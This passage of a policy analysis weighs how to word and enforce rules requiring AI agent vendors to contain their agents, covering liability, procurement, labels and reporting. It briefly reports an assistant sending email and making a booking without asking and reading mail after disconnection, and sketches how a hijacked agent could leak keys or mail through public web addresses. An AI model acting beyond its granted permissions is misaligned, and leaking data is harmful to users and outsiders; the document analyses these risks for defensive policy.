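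The same edit would make the rule ineffective for coding agents, which could then send stolen keys to any public address. This is a good argument for tiers. The edit also leaves a gap for the browser agent, which could read the user's mail and then pass the contents to a stranger by opening a public page whose address contains them. A drafter could bar the agent from public pages after it opens a private one, but then it couldn't compare the user's mortgage with other banks' offers, and no wording avoids that trade-off.

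With a *business tool for building agents*, it is unclear who supplies the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. HubSpot, for example, could say its customer built the agent, and the customer could say it only filled in HubSpot's template.

Adding "or a tool for building one" after "AI agent" would put the duty on the platform, which can make every new agent start with no connections. "User" should become "administrator", since the employee who builds an agent may never use it. HubSpot already requires approval for its agents' actions by default. But customers can set an agent to start automatically, for instance when a record changes, and it can then work in the background without approval. Under clause 2, such an agent would still need limits that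 don't depend on approval.

Some accidents with a *personal assistant connected to email and payments* are the kind the rule should cover. Vogel describes two involving an assistant called Instinct. It sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without asking first. When another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find restaurants with free tables, it booked one and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Clause 1 would require separate permission to read mail and to send it, and to search for a table and to reserve one, because these are separate account functions.

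The rule fails once the owner lets the assistant send email, because that permission covers every recipient and message. If clause 1 also listed "recipients and amounts", the owner could allow only messages to existing contacts and purchases of up to $50. A hijacked assistant could not then email 10,000 strangers, though it could still threaten a client who has already paid.

The mandate's verb tense also matters. One person who tried Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting the account. The wording "has granted" arguably still permits this, whereas "currently allows" would make it a breach.

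Clause 1 clearly excludes a free open-source agent with no company behind it, because the clause applies only to businesses. Changing "a business" to "anyone" would cover volunteers but might drive them to stop publishing. The work of adding containment is a weaker excuse for omitting it than it was. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that Amazon's cloud company has released a free open-source sandbox that takes an agent's earlier actions into account before letting it run a command.

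A more useful edit is "supplies or hosts", which would cover cloud companies that offer ready-made installations of a free agent. These companies can change a setting for all their new customers at once. The rule still wouldn't cover someone who downloads the code to a home computer.

### When responsibility is split or the supplier is abroad

The duty to contain an agent should fall on whoever ships the software that carries out the model's actions, even if another company trained the model. The limits are part of that software, so Cursor can restrict what its agent reaches whichever company's model it uses. Vendors often object that they can't answer for a model they didn't make. That is a fair objection to a rule about how the model behaves, but a much weaker one to a containment rule.

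Connected accounts are harder, because a vendor can only pass on the choices that the other service offers. No default at Cursor, for example, could have narrowed the token in the PocketOS case. A complete law would also require the companies that run accounts to offer limited access, such as a token that can manage web domains but not delete storage. Some of these companies are already restricting agents without a law. Vogel reports that JPMorganChase's chief executive refused to let in unvetted outside agents and that the head of the brokerage Schwab said the company was blocking unauthorised ones.

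In Europe, a new mandate would add to many existing rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the AI Act and seven other EU laws, plus rules for particular industries, that can all apply to an agent's provider at the same time. The mandate's drafters could let one set of test results count under several of them.

Foreign vendors with no local offices or bank accounts can ignore a fine. Moore describes how lawmakers have dealt with such cases by regulating intermediaries. In 2006, Congress made payment networks block transactions with online casinos, which could not operate without card payments. App stores, payment companies and cloud hosts could similarly refuse agents that fail the script test. Some of these companies sell agents themselves, so this would give them power over competitors. The test would therefore have to be public and refusals open to appeal.

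Foreign vendors that want to comply need help because testing the same product in every country is expensive. Singapore has agreed with Finland, Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan to recognise one another's security labels for connected devices, according to the Chinese research institute CAICT (2026).

### Government purchasing

Instead of imposing a mandate, a government could refuse to buy agents that ship without containment. Publishing information or awarding labels would be even less intrusive. These instruments correct different market failures.

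| Instrument | Market failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Containment mandate | Vendors fear losing users to a looser rival | Harm after users opt out |
| Purchasing conditions | Buyers cannot check quality, and vendors see no sales in security | Products governments don't buy |
| Labels | Buyers cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one | Harm to outsiders |
| Public reporting | Nobody knows how often limits come off or agents cause harm | Victims who cannot trace the agent |

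A government is large enough to test what it buys, and its contracts can make up for customers a vendor loses to an easier-to-use product. It also has some reason to care about outsiders, since its AI agents handle citizens' records. In addition to its public label, Singapore has a body that evaluates technology products for its government agencies (Tan, 2023, *Cybersecurity Certification/Labelling Schemes*).

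The US government took this approach in 2007, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to run Windows in a standard secure configuration that grew out of an Air Force project. Agencies also had to require software suppliers to certify that their products worked under it, and ordinary programs had to run without administrator rights. Suppliers who met these requirements had little reason to write a second version for everybody else, so private customers could also benefit. But Microsoft did not make the government's settings the default for home users.

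Agent vendors could split their products in the same way, with a locked edition for government and a looser one for the public. A government buyer could prevent this by requiring the same defaults in the vendor's ordinary product, though some vendors might then decline the contract. Purchasing conditions would have little effect on personal assistants that no ministry would buy, and those assistants often put outsiders at risk.

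### Labels and public reporting

People say they would use security labels. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked people to choose among imaginary security cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables that differed in features, whether they carried a label, and price, which ranged from an average for the product to 40% more. Participants were significantly more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay most for better features, but for two of the seven labels they would pay as much for security.

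The result is probably inflated, because survey participants could choose the safer camera without spending any money. The label also described the buyer's own device, not a risk to strangers.

Agents would need a simple label, even though vendors would have a lot to disclose. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, surveyed 500 people. Participants at first expected the most detailed labels to be the most helpful, but moved towards less demanding designs once they had to compare products. Buyers might not read much more than three grades, one each for files, network access and accounts.

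Singapore has gone furthest with a working scheme. It launched its cybersecurity label for connected devices in 2020. *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), reports that 870 products had earned the label by mid-February 2026. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore describes four levels, which combine self-declaration with independent testing. The number of products shows that manufacturers will take part, but not that attacks have fallen.

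Singapore requires home routers to reach the first level of its otherwise voluntary label, which includes unique default passwords, before they can be sold, and it will raise the minimum to the second level by the end of 2027. MDDI has said it is reviewing whether to require the assessment for other devices, such as internet-connected cameras. A voluntary label can thus become mandatory for the riskiest products, with tests and testers already in place. A government could start with a voluntary label for agents and later make the lowest level compulsory for those that run commands or spend money.

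The American scheme shows the risk of delay, which matters because an agent can go through dozens of versions in two years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. The company leading the programme withdrew in December 2025 after an FCC investigation into its ties to China, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and the FCC (2026) named a replacement in April. In August, the companies it had conditionally approved to award the label still could not do so, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

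A fixed label works poorly for agents because the buyer can change the limits right after installing the product. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that agents working directly on a computer show users that a sandbox is active and report its condition, such as its age and whether anything has leaked out. Many products already show that a sandbox exists, but not its condition. Researchers would still have to work out which signs reliably reveal a broken sandbox, and how to test for them without letting an agent escape.

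Public reporting has a better record than labels, at least in related fields. Moore cites evidence that an American law requiring factories to report their toxic emissions led them to emit less. After states began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, identity theft fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

The emissions law seems to have worked partly because neighbours could look up the factory down the road, but someone who receives a fraudulent email has no list of agents to consult. Reports on how many users loosen each limit would help regulators more than victims. Vendors that already log their users' settings could produce these reports at little cost.
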